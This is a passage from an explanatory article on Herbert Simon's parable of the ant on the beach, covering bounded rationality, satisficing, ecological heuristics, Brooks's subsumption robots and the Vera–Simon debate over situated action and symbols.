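# Simon's ant on the beach: complex behavior from a complex environment

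## What Simon claimed about the ant and about people

Simon's ant is a parable by Herbert Simon (1916–2001) about where complex behavior comes from. An ant walks home across a beach by a route so crooked that it is hard to describe, but the route is crooked only because the ant is going around things on the beach. Simon used the story to introduce his proposal that human thinking looks complicated mostly because the problems people think about are complicated.

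Simon was an American social scientist who trained in political science and won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. He spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University, where he and Allen Newell wrote some of the first artificial intelligence programs. The parable comes from lectures he gave at MIT in 1968 and published the next year as *The Sciences of the Artificial*. He revised the book twice, and his last version of the story is in the third edition, Simon (1996).

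### The path on the beach

Simon describes an ant heading roughly for home across a beach. It angles to the right to ease its climb up a small dune, goes around a pebble, and stops briefly to exchange information with another ant. To avoid reading purposes into the ant's movements, Simon draws its path and shows the unlabeled sketch to a friend. The path could be that of a skier on a rocky slope, a sloop beating upwind among shoals, or even a student searching for a proof in geometry.

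The ant's path is not straight because the ant has a general sense of where home lies but cannot foresee the obstacles in between. "His horizons are very close," Simon writes, so the ant deals with each obstacle when it gets there and gives little thought to the next. This makes it easy to trap in a deep detour. Another small creature with a home in the same place might well follow a very similar path.

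Simon then imagines an automaton about the size of an ant, with similar legs and senses, that follows a few rules, climbing steep slopes obliquely and going around obstacles it cannot cross. He asks how different its behavior would be from the ant's but doesn't answer, though he had machines in mind. Around 1950, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter had built an electromechanical "turtle" that explored a room and returned to its nest to recharge. According to *Models of Environment* (2016), Simon had already acknowledged in 1956 that his own model of choice resembled Walter's robots. In the third edition, he added a footnote on Rodney Brooks's robots.

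### A caution and a hypothesis

Simon's story contains two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that complex behavior alone is not evidence of a complex mechanism. The imagined automaton is enough to support this claim, because if one simple device could have left the same track, nobody can infer from the track that the walker is complicated. This would be true even if real ants turned out to be extremely complicated.

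The other claim is about what ants are like. "An ant, viewed as a behaving system, is quite simple," Simon writes, and the apparent complexity of its behavior is "largely a reflection of the complexity of the environment". He later calls this the hypothesis of simplicity. The hypothesis is empirical and could be wrong. One can test it by assuming the ant has a few simple properties and checking whether they account for what it does on this beach and on similar ones. If they don't, the ant is more complex inside than the hypothesis says, but the caution still holds.

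Simon's claim is about the ant "viewed as a behaving system". He grants that ants are "demonstrably complex" at the level of cells and molecules, but thinks this hardly matters. His reason comes from the book's first chapter, where he distinguishes the inner and outer environments of machines and animals. The inner environment is what a thing consists of and how its parts are organized, and the outer environment is the surroundings in which it operates. Where the inner environment suits the outer one, an observer can often predict a thing's behavior from its goal and surroundings while knowing very little about its insides. Someone looking at an Arctic landscape can guess that the animals will be white. An economist can often guess how a profit-seeking firm will change its prices after a new sales tax without knowing how the firm makes decisions. Very different insides can also do the same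 job, as in birds and airplanes. So an automaton could match the ant's overall behavior while being completely different at the microscopic level.

Some readers disliked this way of setting detail aside. The MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum (1975) quoted the ant hypothesis as one of the most explicit cases of science deliberately distorting reality and then accepting the distorted picture as complete. His complaint would be fair if Simon had claimed that his theory was complete, but Simon held that scientists are usually after "a few properties abstracted from the complex reality".

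A system's inner workings do sometimes "show through", in Simon's phrase. A bridge in normal use behaves like a smooth, level surface, and engineers learn how strong its materials are only when it is overloaded. Much of Simon's evidence about people comes from looking for situations that overload them in a similar way.

### Where the bits come from

A small calculation, which is not Simon's, makes the gap between the caution and the hypothesis exact. Suppose an ant takes 100 steps east, and its only rule is to sidestep to the left whenever a pebble lies directly ahead and then carry on. It meets pebbles at 10 of the 100 steps, chosen at random. Specifying the path means specifying those 10 steps. There are "100 choose 10" ways to pick them, about 17 trillion, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 44, so the path takes about 44 bits to specify. With the same rule and 20 pebbles,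 it would take about 69 bits, and on a bare beach "100 steps east" would describe the whole path.

A different ant, on a bare beach, can leave exactly the same track as the first ant if it carries a list of 10 step numbers in its head and sidesteps at each of them. The 44 bits are then in the ant, which has to remember the list.

The general result concerns the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity and write as K. For an ant that follows fixed rules,

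K(path) ≤ K(ant) + K(beach) + c.

The proof starts with the shortest program for the ant (including where it starts and when it stops) and the shortest program for the beach, each in a format that marks its own end. A standard simulator runs the ant on the beach and prints the path. Together, the two programs and the simulator describe the path, so its shortest description cannot be longer than their combined length. The constant c is the length of the simulator, which is the same for every ant and every beach. If an ant acts partly at random, its description must include the results of its coin flips.

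A complicated path therefore requires complexity in the ant or the beach, but the bound doesn't show which. A simple path doesn't prove that the ant is simple either, since an ant with a large repertoire may also walk straight when nothing is in its way. Telling the two ants in the example apart requires a second beach, such as the same one with the pebbles moved. There the rule-following ant takes a new path, while the ant with the list repeats its old one. This is why it matters that Simon wanted his few simple properties to cover "similar environments" and not just the beach in the story.

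### From the ant to the thinking person

Simon repeats the hypothesis with "human beings" in place of the ant. (The 1981 text of the chapter, *The Psychology of Thinking*, has "a man"; the claim is the same.) He hedges it in two ways. First, he considers only thinking and leaves out the "whole person" with "glands and viscera", although he says he believes the hypothesis there too. Second, he counts a person's memory as part of the environment. People store a great deal of information that the right stimulus can call up, and he prefers to see this store less as part of the organism than as part of what the organism adapts to. He attributes to the organism itself only a handful of fixed characteristics that limit how well thought can fit itself to a problem. He says everything else in thinking is learned.

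His main exhibit is a puzzle that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had used in research in the 1950s. Each letter stands for a different digit, and the sum has to work:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD      D = 5
  ------
  ROBERT
```

There are 3,628,800 ways to assign ten digits to ten letters. The hint that D is 5 leaves 362,880. Someone who tried one a minute, forty hours a week, would need almost three years to try them all, so people must use another method. Simon notes that it takes only a few assumptions about the human mind to rule out this kind of search: mental arithmetic takes seconds, the steps come one at a time, and new information does not go into memory in a split second.

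A better method is to start from the right, assign one digit at a time and abandon a set of assignments as soon as it leads to a contradiction. Since 5 + 5 = 10, T is 0 and a 1 carries over. If L is 1, then R is 3. But R must also equal 5 plus G (plus any carry) in the leftmost column, so it cannot be 3, and every assignment that begins this way is ruled out at once. The whole search tree has 68 branches.

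A solver who looks for the most constrained column can do better still. In the second column from the right, L + L + 1 ends in R, so R is odd. The leftmost column makes R larger than 5, so it is 7 or 9. In the second column from the left, O plus E ends in O, which can happen only if E is 0 or 9, and T is already 0. So E is 9, which leaves 7 for R. Then A must be 4, with a carry from the column to its right, so L is 8 rather than 3. The leftmost column gives G = 1. That leaves 2, 3 and 6 for N, B and O, and six arrangements to try. The answer is 526485 + 197485 = 723970.

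Simon concludes that once a solver has picked a strategy, the course of the search depends only on the structure of the problem. An observer could work out which strategy the solver was using and, from the solver's mistakes, something about the solver's memory, but would learn almost nothing about neurons.

This is mostly an analysis of the puzzle, though, and people used different strategies on it. Those more comfortable with mathematics used more sophisticated ones. Miłkowski (2017) reports in *Situatedness and Embodiment of Computational Systems* that, in Newell and Simon's longer study of problem solving, solvers differed in the structure, method and content of the programs that described them, and not just in the settings of one shared program. But they all had the same puzzle, so the puzzle cannot explain the differences. Miłkowski makes this point in Simon's defense. The philosopher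 John Haugeland had read the parable as good news for psychologists, since it placed most of the complexity outside people and hence outside the psychologists' problem. Miłkowski calls that a huge simplification, because Simon and Newell explained individual differences by what each person had learned.

### The limits of memory

Apart from strategy, the one human trait that stood out in the puzzle experiments was a limited short-term memory. People forgot where they were in the puzzle, which digits they had assigned and what they had assumed. Simon found the same limit in other tasks and quantified it.

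Simon measures memory in chunks. A chunk is the largest familiar piece of whatever a person is taking in, so for an English reader CAT is one chunk and QUV is three. People can hold about seven chunks in short-term memory, enough to carry a telephone number from the directory to the phone, but only two if almost any other task comes in between. Moving a chunk into long-term memory takes roughly eight seconds, a figure Simon got partly by recalculating the results of old experiments. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorized nonsense syllables in the 1880s with himself as the only subject, needed ten to twelve seconds per syllable. College students in the 1930s needed ten to fifteen, and when the syllables came twice as fast, they took about twice as many rounds but the same total time.

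Simon acknowledged that the constancy holds only to within "a factor of two" and that the figure varies a good deal with how meaningful the material is. Some of his support was also a prediction he had not yet tested. In one kind of experiment, people have to work out which feature, such as yellow or square, defines a set of cards. An efficient strategy would rule out about half of the remaining candidates on each card, but people given only about four seconds per card need far more cards than that strategy would require. Simon attributed this to short-term memory and predicted that instruction and twenty or thirty seconds per card would fix the problem.

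The chess evidence is stronger. Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist, showed people positions from real games for about five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the board from memory. Masters and grandmasters placed 20 to 24 pieces almost without error, while weak players got hardly any right. When the same number of pieces were placed at random, the masters did only slightly better than the weak players. If the masters had relied on a special gift for visual imagery, they should have done well on the random boards too. Simon's explanation is that a master sees familiar relations among pieces, such as a castled king with its usual defenders, and stores each relation as one chunk. To show that this was feasible, he wrote down a position from memory as nine such relations, with the remaining pieces on their starting squares.

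### Memory as part of the beach

De Groot's result fits the hypothesis of simplicity very well if one accepts Simon's second restriction. The master and the beginner have much the same equipment, and they differ because the master has learned a stock of patterns over years. Simon counts that stock as environment, even though it is inside the master's head. If everything learned counts as environment, one can reasonably question whether the hypothesis still has much content.

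In the bound above, the restriction moves bits from K(ant) to K(beach), which leaves the total unchanged and makes the ant simpler by definition. Similarly, a computer's processor may be quite simple while its stored programs run to millions of lines, and anyone who counts the programs as part of the environment can call the computer simple no matter what it does. If memory counts as part of the environment, complex behavior that a person could have learned can never be evidence against the hypothesis.

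Simon's claim that the fixed equipment is small and much the same from task to task is still testable. He considers the "nativist" view that no child could learn to speak without basic machinery for language built in at birth. If that machinery were used only for language, his short list would be missing a substantial part of the inner environment. He replies that language probably uses the same memory structures as the rest of thinking. De Groot's random boards also tested the claim, because if masters had remembered them easily, that would have shown a difference in equipment.

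But this is a narrower claim than the story of the ant suggests. Anyone can inspect the beach, but to predict a chess master's recall, one has to know what the master has learned as well as what is on the board. Simon accepts that, so far as behavior depends on learned technique, knowledge about it is "sociological in nature rather than psychological", because it is knowledge of what people pick up when they grow up in a particular society. He also concedes, in a line that Miłkowski quotes, that there is "a certain arbitrariness" in drawing the boundary between inner and outer.

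### Is the inner environment really simple?

Robert Rupert, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, challenges Simon's claim of inner simplicity in *Embodied Functionalism and Inner Complexity*. Rupert admires Simon and thinks his views can be made consistent, but sees a tension between that claim and much else in Simon's work.

Rupert argues that being well adapted does not imply being simple. Many highly organized systems could behave adaptively, and a system may need a complex structure to cope with a wide range of tasks. He also doubts that inner structure shows in behavior only occasionally. People nearly always think under time pressure, with moods and distractions in the background, so the conditions Simon compares to an overloaded bridge are normal for them. Simon's own research found many more inner characteristics than the two or three he lists. For example, chess players repeatedly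 return to the same line of play, looking a little deeper each time. Newell and Simon said that the game does not require this and that a differently organized player could search more efficiently. Rupert would add the workings of attention, the way associations guide recall, and the tendency to discount the future.

The first of these arguments exposes a real weakness, because Simon does say that one could derive the hypothesis as a corollary of his general account of adapted things. Elsewhere in the chapter he is more careful, writing that the general account gives the hypothesis only "some a priori probability" and that the rest of the support has to come from the experiments.

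Simon's text also contains the best reply on the number of inner characteristics. After reviewing the memory experiments, he says that there may be other parameters and that other experiments may reveal them. He concludes only that "we should not look for great complexity in the laws governing human behavior" where the behavior is simple and the environment complex. On that reading, a longer list of parameters is compatible with his claim as long as each is a general limit that appears across many tasks, as the limit on short-term memory does. Rupert's examples are harder to reconcile with the claim if they turn out to be many separate quirks that interact, since a person would then need a long description even with all learned knowledge set aside. Simon never says how many parameters would be too many. His third edition already has more than the first lectures needed, since in it he says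 that experts take a second or two, instead of eight, to add new information to patterns they already know.

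## Bounded rationality: how simple rules succeed in structured surroundings

More than a decade before he told the story of the ant, Simon asked how little inner equipment an organism needs. In two papers, published in 1955 and 1956, he proposed a theory of choice for organisms with limited information, memory and ability to calculate. By 1957 he was calling this bounded rationality. The parable restates the papers' main idea in an image that later writers took up, but the papers are more exact, with rules definite enough that one can work out how well a rule does and in what surroundings it fails.

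### Settling for good enough

Simon argued against "economic man", the figure in traditional economic theory who knows the options, can rank every outcome and calculates which option is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he wrote that there was "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. He proposed that people often divide outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, look at options one after another, and take the first that is satisfactory. Psychologists call the dividing line an aspiration level. In the 1956 paper, Simon named this kind of choice satisficing.

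Simon's example is someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. An economist might object that $25,000 is better than $16,000, so a rule that treats both as "satisfactory" ignores a difference the seller cares about. Simon replies that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A seller who refuses $16,000 may therefore never be offered $25,000.

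How much the seller loses by satisficing depends on the aspiration level. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one offer comes each day, equally likely to be anywhere from $10,000 to $20,000, and that the seller must accept the third day's offer if he refuses the first two. A seller who holds out for $15,000 on the first two days gets $16,875 on average. According to a result in Simon's appendix, the best policy is to refuse any offer below what the seller can expect to get by waiting. Here the seller would hold out for $16,250 on the first day and $15,000 on the second, which averages $16,953, or $78 more. A seller who holds out for $19,500 on both days averages only about $15,460, because he usually has to take the third day's offer.

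To find the best policy, the seller needs to know the odds of every possible offer on every future day. Simon's more "bumbling" seller doesn't know these odds, and instead starts with a high price, watches the offers, and adjusts the price until someone meets it. Simon suggests as a general principle, which he admits is vague, that aspirations rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when such options are hard to find. The market therefore partly determines the seller's price, much as the beach partly determines the ant's path.

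Simon also tried the approach on chess, where eight moves by each player can unfold in about 10²⁴ legal ways. He looked for a line that led to a clearly won position and dropped any line that Black could spoil. He analyzed two middle-game positions this way, examining fewer than 100 variations in each. He noted that searching so few variations works because a good share of winning positions in chess are recognizably winning. If most wins looked like draws until the last move, the same method would do badly.

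### A creature that looks for food

The 1955 paper was mostly about the organism, and Simon promised a sequel about the environment. In that sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, he imagined a creature that needs only food and lives in a maze of branching paths. A few points in the maze have food, and the creature can see a short way ahead. If it sees food, it goes there and eats. Otherwise, it picks a branch at random. If it goes too long without eating, it dies.

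Four numbers describe the situation. A fraction p of the points have food, each point has d branches leading onward, the creature sees v moves ahead, and it can make H moves between meals. Each move brings about dᵛ new points into view at the edge of its vision. Since it needs v moves to reach food that it sees v moves away, it has to spot some within its first H − v moves. In that time it sees about

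n = dᵛ × (H − v)

points. It starves only if all of them are empty, and the chance of that is about

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose food is at only one point in 10,000, each point has ten branches, and the creature sees three moves ahead and has 100 moves to spot a meal. It sees 1,000 new points per move and 100,000 in all, which contain ten meals on average. The chance that they contain none is about 1 in 22,000. The creature runs this risk for each meal, so at two meals a day it would survive about thirty years on average.

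The result is very sensitive to some of the numbers, as changing them one at a time shows (H is 103 throughout).

| Change | Points seen in time | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Sees two moves ahead | 10,100 | 36% |
| Sees four moves ahead | 990,000 | 1 in 10⁴³ |
| Food is ten times rarer | 100,000 | 37% |

Slightly better eyesight can save a creature that would otherwise die, because the number of points it can see grows exponentially with the number of moves it can see ahead. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision and fairly direct movement matter when food is rare. The creature in the last row of the table is identical to the one in the first row and follows the same rule, but because its surroundings are different, it will probably die within a few meals.

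Simon's creature has no utility function, a scale that assigns every outcome a value so that all outcomes can be compared. It doesn't need one even if it has to find water as well as food. Each need has its own deadline, so the creature can attend to the more pressing one without deciding how much water a meal is worth. In his autobiography, *Models of My Life* (1991), Simon called the model a "practicable design for a creature of bounded rationality".

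He liked it enough to turn it into a short story, "The Apple". Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle whose doors open only one way, and he looks through glass doors for rooms with a table of food. He spends about three hours a day searching and is never in real danger. One day he passes up a meal because it comes with rye bread and he would prefer French. He develops a taste for ripe olives too, and his searches get longer. His higher aspiration level means that fewer rooms count as having food, although the castle itself hasn't changed.

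The formula makes strong assumptions about the maze. Food must be scattered at random, so that one empty stretch doesn't make another more likely. Paths must keep leading to new points, and food must not run out. *The Advantage of Foraging Myopically* (2018) describes a forager in a world where nothing replaces the food it eats. It will eventually starve, however long it can go between meals. In a more favorable environment, even a creature simpler than Simon's can survive. Todd, Wilson and colleagues (1994) simulated creatures with no senses or internal states, and some of them survived and prospered.

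These models are good support for the caution and weaker support for the hypothesis of simplicity. They show that simple mechanisms can cope, but not that any actual animal works this way. They also let us specify what an environment must be like for a simple mechanism to be enough.

### The two blades of the scissors

In 1990 Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors cutting. One blade is the structure of the task environment, and the other is what the actor can compute. Explaining the behavior requires studying both.

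According to *Bounding rationality to the world* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2003), economists and psychologists nonetheless often studied only one blade of Simon's scissors. The paper describes economists who treated bounded rationality as optimization with extra costs. On this view, a person buying a used car stops looking when the cost of looking further exceeds the benefit. But to calculate that point, the buyer has to foresee what more searching would turn up, which can be harder than the original problem. Many psychologists meanwhile used "bounded rationality" as a name for the mistakes people make because their minds are limited.

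Some of those mistakes depend on how the questions are chosen. In studies of overconfidence, people answer general-knowledge questions and say how sure they are, and their confidence tends to exceed their accuracy. Gigerenzer and two colleagues found in 1991 that this overconfidence disappeared when they drew the questions at random from a real environment instead of selecting them. A later review of more than a hundred studies confirmed the result. A clue that is usually reliable looks unreliable if an experimenter collects the cases where it misleads.

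Todd and Gigerenzer study how simple rules of thumb, or heuristics, succeed by exploiting patterns in the surroundings, an approach they call ecological rationality. They build each heuristic from rules for searching, stopping and deciding, and specify it closely enough to run on a computer. They then analyze which environments it suits and test whether people use it there.

Their simplest example is the recognition heuristic. When asked which of two cities is larger, a person who has heard of only one picks that one. The heuristic works because people hear more about large cities than about small ones. Todd and Gigerenzer report that in laboratory experiments, 90% or more of participants relied on it when recognition was a guide to the answer.

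A rule like this can make ignorance useful. Suppose someone recognizes half the cities on a long list and has to pick the larger city in each pair. When only one name is familiar, the familiar city is larger 80% of the time. When both are familiar, the person's other knowledge gives the right answer 60% of the time, and when neither is, the person guesses. About half of all pairs contain one familiar name, a quarter contain two and a quarter contain none, so the overall score is 0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 50%, or 67.5%. Someone who recognizes every city can never use the rule and scores 60%. But if people hear about cities for reasons unrelated to size, the 80% drops to 50% and the first person's score drops to 52.5%.

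When both names are familiar, another heuristic, called take-the-best, compares the options on one clue at a time, starting with the most reliable, and decides as soon as a clue favors one of them. How well it matches multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighing all the clues together, depends on the clues' weights. If three yes-or-no clues deserve weights of 4, 2 and 1, an option that wins on the first clue cannot lose overall, because the other two add up to only 3. Take-the-best then always gives the same answer as the full sum. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, it picks the wrong option when both lesser clues favor the one that lost on the first. Where data are scarce, take-the-best can predict better than the weighted sum, because it has fewer quantities to estimate and is therefore less likely to fit noise.

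The structure of an environment can make even the best option easy to find. *Sorting and filtering as effective rational choice procedures* (2018) models choosers who can sort and filter their options, as many shopping websites allow. Someone who wants the cheapest item can sort by price with one click and take the top result, which is exactly what economic man would buy. The paper also argues that research since Simon has examined people's internal limits in great detail but mostly ignored the structure of the environment, which he considered just as important.

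### What picks the rule?

Each of these heuristics fails in some environments, so a person who has several needs a way to choose among them. A critic can accept every result above and still argue that the real intelligence lies in that choice. If it takes a sophisticated mind to tell when to use the recognition heuristic, the simple rules are only the visible part of a complicated mechanism. The 90% figure is not evidence against this objection, because it comes from situations where the heuristic fits. Answering the objection requires evidence about how readily people abandon the heuristic where it doesn't fit, and how they know to do so.

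Part of the reply is that some heuristics need no selector. The recognition heuristic applies only when a person recognizes exactly one of two names, and someone who recognizes both has to use something else. Simon gave a similar answer for aspiration levels in 1955. He allowed for a "hierarchy of rational mechanisms", in which a slower process adjusts the level that a faster one uses. The slower process can be as crude as lowering the price when nobody bids. Todd and Gigerenzer attribute the rest to evolution and learning, which they say built the mind's "adaptive toolbox" of heuristics to suit the environments people meet.

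This last answer explains where a complicated selector could have come from, but it doesn't make the selector simple. If a toolbox holds 16 rules, naming one takes only 4 bits. But if a person meets 1,000 kinds of task and the right rule for each follows no pattern, the person must carry a list of 4,000 bits, like the ant that memorized its sidesteps. If short tests, such as whether exactly one name is familiar, each settle hundreds of cases, a few lines can replace the list. So whether the objection holds depends on how orderly the match between tasks and rules is, which is partly a fact about the world.

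Simon could have said that a learned list belongs to memory and therefore to the environment, but his own papers make that harder to defend. In 1955 he wrote that the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism", by which he meant fixed limits, such as how fast an animal can run or a person can calculate. The parable leaves those limits inside the organism. If he counted both the limits and the learning as environment, his claim that the organism is simple would cover very little.

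A related dispute is whether satisficing is optimization under limited resources or a rejection of optimization. *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (2012) considers a chooser who samples options at random until resources run out and keeps the best one found. An observer can describe these choices as the solution to a constrained optimization problem, although the chooser never solves one. On that account, the two views may describe the same behavior, and only evidence about how the chooser decides can distinguish them.

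*Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025) formalizes Simon's thresholds, replacing rigid cutoffs with "soft thresholds" that have adjustable tolerances. This makes "good enough" more exact, but the tolerances still need values, and a mechanism that sets them well in one environment may set them badly in another.

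## Robots without a central map, and what real ants remember

Simon only imagined an automaton that would cross the beach by following a few rules. In the mid-1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, began building machines of roughly that kind. Simon thought the machinery inside an ant or a person was simple, but he assumed that people think by manipulating symbols in memory. Brooks drew a more radical lesson from his machines, arguing that much intelligent behavior doesn't need an internal model of the world.

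### A robot in three layers

Earlier mobile robots worked from a model of their surroundings. Shakey, which SRI in California built in the late 1960s, mapped what it sensed, and a planning program then found a route on the map. According to *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991), Shakey and its successors were extremely slow, mostly because of perception and map-building, even though they ran in specially prepared places where almost nothing changed. In some of Shakey's runs, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, but usually only once in many hours.

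A robot's plan based on a map can fail as soon as someone moves the furniture, and the robot has to look again to detect the change. In "Intelligence without representation", which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991, Brooks proposed that robots work without a map and keep looking instead, so that the world serves as its own model.

Brooks's design, the subsumption architecture, consists of layers of simple behaviors, each linking sensors to action, with no central model of the world. His first robot of this type, Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars and a device that measured how far it had rolled. The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. It stopped the robot if something was dead ahead. It also treated each nearby object as a force pushing the robot away, added up the forces, and turned the robot in the resulting direction if the total was large enough. With only this layer running,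 Brooks says in How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached and then "scurry away".

The second layer made Allen wander by generating a new random heading every ten seconds or so. It combined this heading with the push from nearby obstacles and sent the result to the motors in place of the bottom layer's command. Brooks called this kind of replacement "suppression". The higher layer's signal blocks the lower layer's until the higher layer stops sending, and then the lower layer takes over again. The third layer made Allen explore by using the sonars to find a distant open spot and suppressing the random heading with a heading toward that spot.

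Suppose someone steps in front of Allen while it is exploring. The push from the new obstacle bends its course, the rolling device measures how far it has strayed, and the third layer corrects the heading. An observer would see Allen go around the person and continue to its destination, although it has no plan for getting around people. LibreTexts' *The Roots of Forward Engineering* describes it as a common mistake to attribute all the complexity of such behavior to the agent's internal processes, and equates this mistake with ignoring Simon's ant.

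### Did Simon ignore his own ant?

Brooks also used the ant in "Intelligence without representation." He credited Simon with seeing that complex behavior may come from a complex environment, but accused him of ignoring the implications once he turned to humans.

Taken literally, the charge is wrong, because Simon had already extended the hypothesis to people in *The Psychology of Thinking* in 1981, before Brooks built Allen. Brooks put the complaint more fairly in *Intelligence Without Reason*, where he granted that Simon had speculated about people but objected that within two pages Simon had reduced human behavior to cryptarithmetic. This objection is accurate, since the cryptarithmetic problem DONALD + GERALD appears on the page after the hypothesis about human beings.

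Brooks and Simon both thought the machinery behind behavior was simple, but they disagreed about what that machinery was. Brooks held that people spend most of the day on routine activity in a changing but fairly benign world, and little of it solving problems or planning. Simon's evidence came from puzzles, chess and lists of syllables, where the body and the room hardly matter. Because he counted memory as part of the environment, he could still call the organism simple even if much of its behavior depended on stored symbols.

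Simon evidently didn't see Brooks's robots as a threat. His 1996 footnote cites Brooks's 1986 paper for an example of robots that get around with modest vision. The footnote also mentions Navlab, a vehicle that steered itself on public highways from Washington, D.C., to San Diego in the summer of 1995.

### Are the robot's signals symbols?

Simon had already answered Brooks at length in *Situated Action* (Vera and Simon, 1993), written with Alonso Vera, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon. The paper addressed a family of views, known as situated action, that behavior comes mostly from moment-to-moment interaction with surroundings, with little planning. Some supporters also denied that such behavior involves symbols or representations. Vera and Simon replied that the systems these supporters admired were full of both.

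Vera and Simon's argument depends on defining a symbol broadly, as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that stands for something, such as an object, a sensation or an action. Brooks's robot Allen turns sonar echoes into numbers, combines them into a force, compares the force with a threshold and issues a command to turn. The numbers stand for things in the room and the command stands for a movement, so Vera and Simon call Brooks's robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems".

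They also doubted that the approach would scale, writing that methods that suit insects may not be enough for harder problems. Navlab's developers had earlier built indoor robots that worked much like Brooks's, but these failed badly outdoors. One version of Navlab steered with a neural network that had learned from video of the road and a human driver's steering. It followed roads well but could not decide to turn left to reach a destination, so a planner with a map made such decisions. The subsumption architecture is also hard to modify, because higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, and even a small change near the bottom can force a redesign of the rest.

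Brooks thought that hybrids, which add a reactive layer to a planner, performed only a little better and merely postponed the point at which the planner's limits would show. Navlab is decent evidence against this, at least for getting to a chosen address. The long highway trip is weaker evidence, because the network could follow a road without a map.

### Two ways to solve the Tower of Hanoi

Vera and Simon's best example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the solver has to move a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from peg A to peg C. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may not put a disk on top of a smaller one.

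One solver works from memory and never needs to look at the pegs. To move three disks to peg C, it must first move the top two to peg B, which requires first moving the smallest to peg C. It stores these unfinished goals in a stack and removes each one after completing it.

The other solver has no stack of goals and instead looks at the pegs afresh after each move. It finds the largest disk that isn't yet on C and moves it there if it can. If other disks are in the way, it tries to move the largest of them to the remaining peg, and so on until it finds a disk that is free to move. At the start, disk 3 (the largest) should go to C, but disk 2 is on top of it. Disk 2 should therefore go to B, but disk 1 is on top of that, so disk 1 goes to C. When the solver looks again, disk 2 is still the largest disk in the way, but it is now free, so it goes to B. Disk 1 is then the only disk in the way,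 and it also goes to B. Disk 3 can now go to C, and three more moves finish the puzzle.

Both solvers make the same seven moves, so you can't tell from the moves which solver made them. But if someone shifts a disk halfway through, the solver with the stack is in "deep and incurable trouble", as Vera and Simon put it, while the one that looks at the pegs carries on from the new position. Covering the pegs stops the solver that looks but not the one with the stack. Likewise, only a change to the beach could distinguish the two ants that left identical tracks.

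Vera and Simon conclude that the solver that looks at the puzzle to choose its moves meets every criterion for situated action and is still clearly a symbolic program. They add that beginners often use some version of this method but tend to rely more on stored goals as they gain skill. With practice, then, memory guides more of their moves and the puzzle in front of them guides fewer.

Relying on what is visible can also lead to mistakes. The psychologist Jill Larkin wrote a program that used the objects in front of it to determine its next step, and compared its behavior with mistakes people made. Of 100 errors she observed in making coffee, 70 happened because people couldn't see something important, such as whether the pot was already full.

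### What "symbol" leaves unexplained

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studied how people use machines, argued in 1987 that plans don't control human action the way they do in planning programs. Someone canoeing through rapids may plan a course beforehand, but once in the current "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on skill. Vera and Simon thought a canoeist who expected to do this would be foolish to set out. They said a good plan includes ways to recover from being knocked off course and reduces the number of emergencies. That is a fair reply to the claim that plans play no part during action, but it doesn't explain how the paddler handles each wave.

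Philip Agre and David Chapman had made the case with Pengi, a program that played a video game in which bees chase a penguin. It chose each move from the current state of the screen, with no plan. They said that a player's complex activity, like that of Simon's ant, might come from using simple strategies in a complex world. Pengi tracked things by their current role, such as "the bee that is chasing me", which could be a different bee a moment later. They argued that such labels aren't symbols in the traditional sense, but Vera and Simon pointed out that by this standard "this" and "she" wouldn't be symbols either.

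William Clancey, a computer scientist at the Institute for Research on Learning, gave the best answer from the other side. In *Situated Action*, a reply with the same main title, Clancey (1993) accepted that symbolic models can describe almost any behavior. But he objected that we learn very little about how vending machines, cats or people work from a term that covers all three. Calling both Allen and a chess program symbol systems doesn't explain why they are so different.

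Clancey also distinguished what a pattern means to an observer from what it means to the system that contains it. Vera and Simon had given DNA as an example of symbols without consciousness. Clancey replied that a biologist can read DNA as a code, but the organism carrying it doesn't interpret it. Similarly, a number in Allen's circuits may mean "wall ahead" to Brooks without meaning anything to Allen.

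Clancey seems right that Vera and Simon win the argument about Allen mainly by defining representation so broadly that almost anything would qualify. But his reply doesn't show that the robots have no representations. If a representation is an internal state that stands for something in the world and guides action, Allen has some, though it discards most of them almost at once. It is more useful to ask what a system stores, for how long, and what it does when its surroundings change, because experiments can answer those questions.

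### A beach with a history

Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation on Navy ships, extended the parable in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). He imagined watching the beach for months after a storm had wiped it clean. Generations of ants leave scent trails and shift grains of sand, slowly forming roads to good feeding spots. A later ant finds food much more efficiently than its ancestors did. It is no smarter and reacts to its surroundings in the same way, but those surroundings now contain the results of its ancestors' work.

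Hutchins's beach has a history, unlike Simon's, and so does most of what people deal with, from charts to cities. Hutchins's version supports the caution, since even efficient, well-directed behavior may not reflect a clever individual. It also makes "the complexity comes from the environment" a less complete explanation. Wind and waves made Simon's dunes, but ants helped make the roads on Hutchins's beach, so a full account of those roads has to include how ants behave.

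### The ant that runs straight home

These arguments all assume that the ant needs almost no memory. Vera and Simon write that it "deals with each obstacle as it comes to it" and doesn't remember whether its last path was longer or shorter. They contrast it with a chimpanzee, which can go straight to hidden food even if a human first carried the chimpanzee there by a roundabout path. They take this as a sign that the chimpanzee has a much richer representation than the ant.

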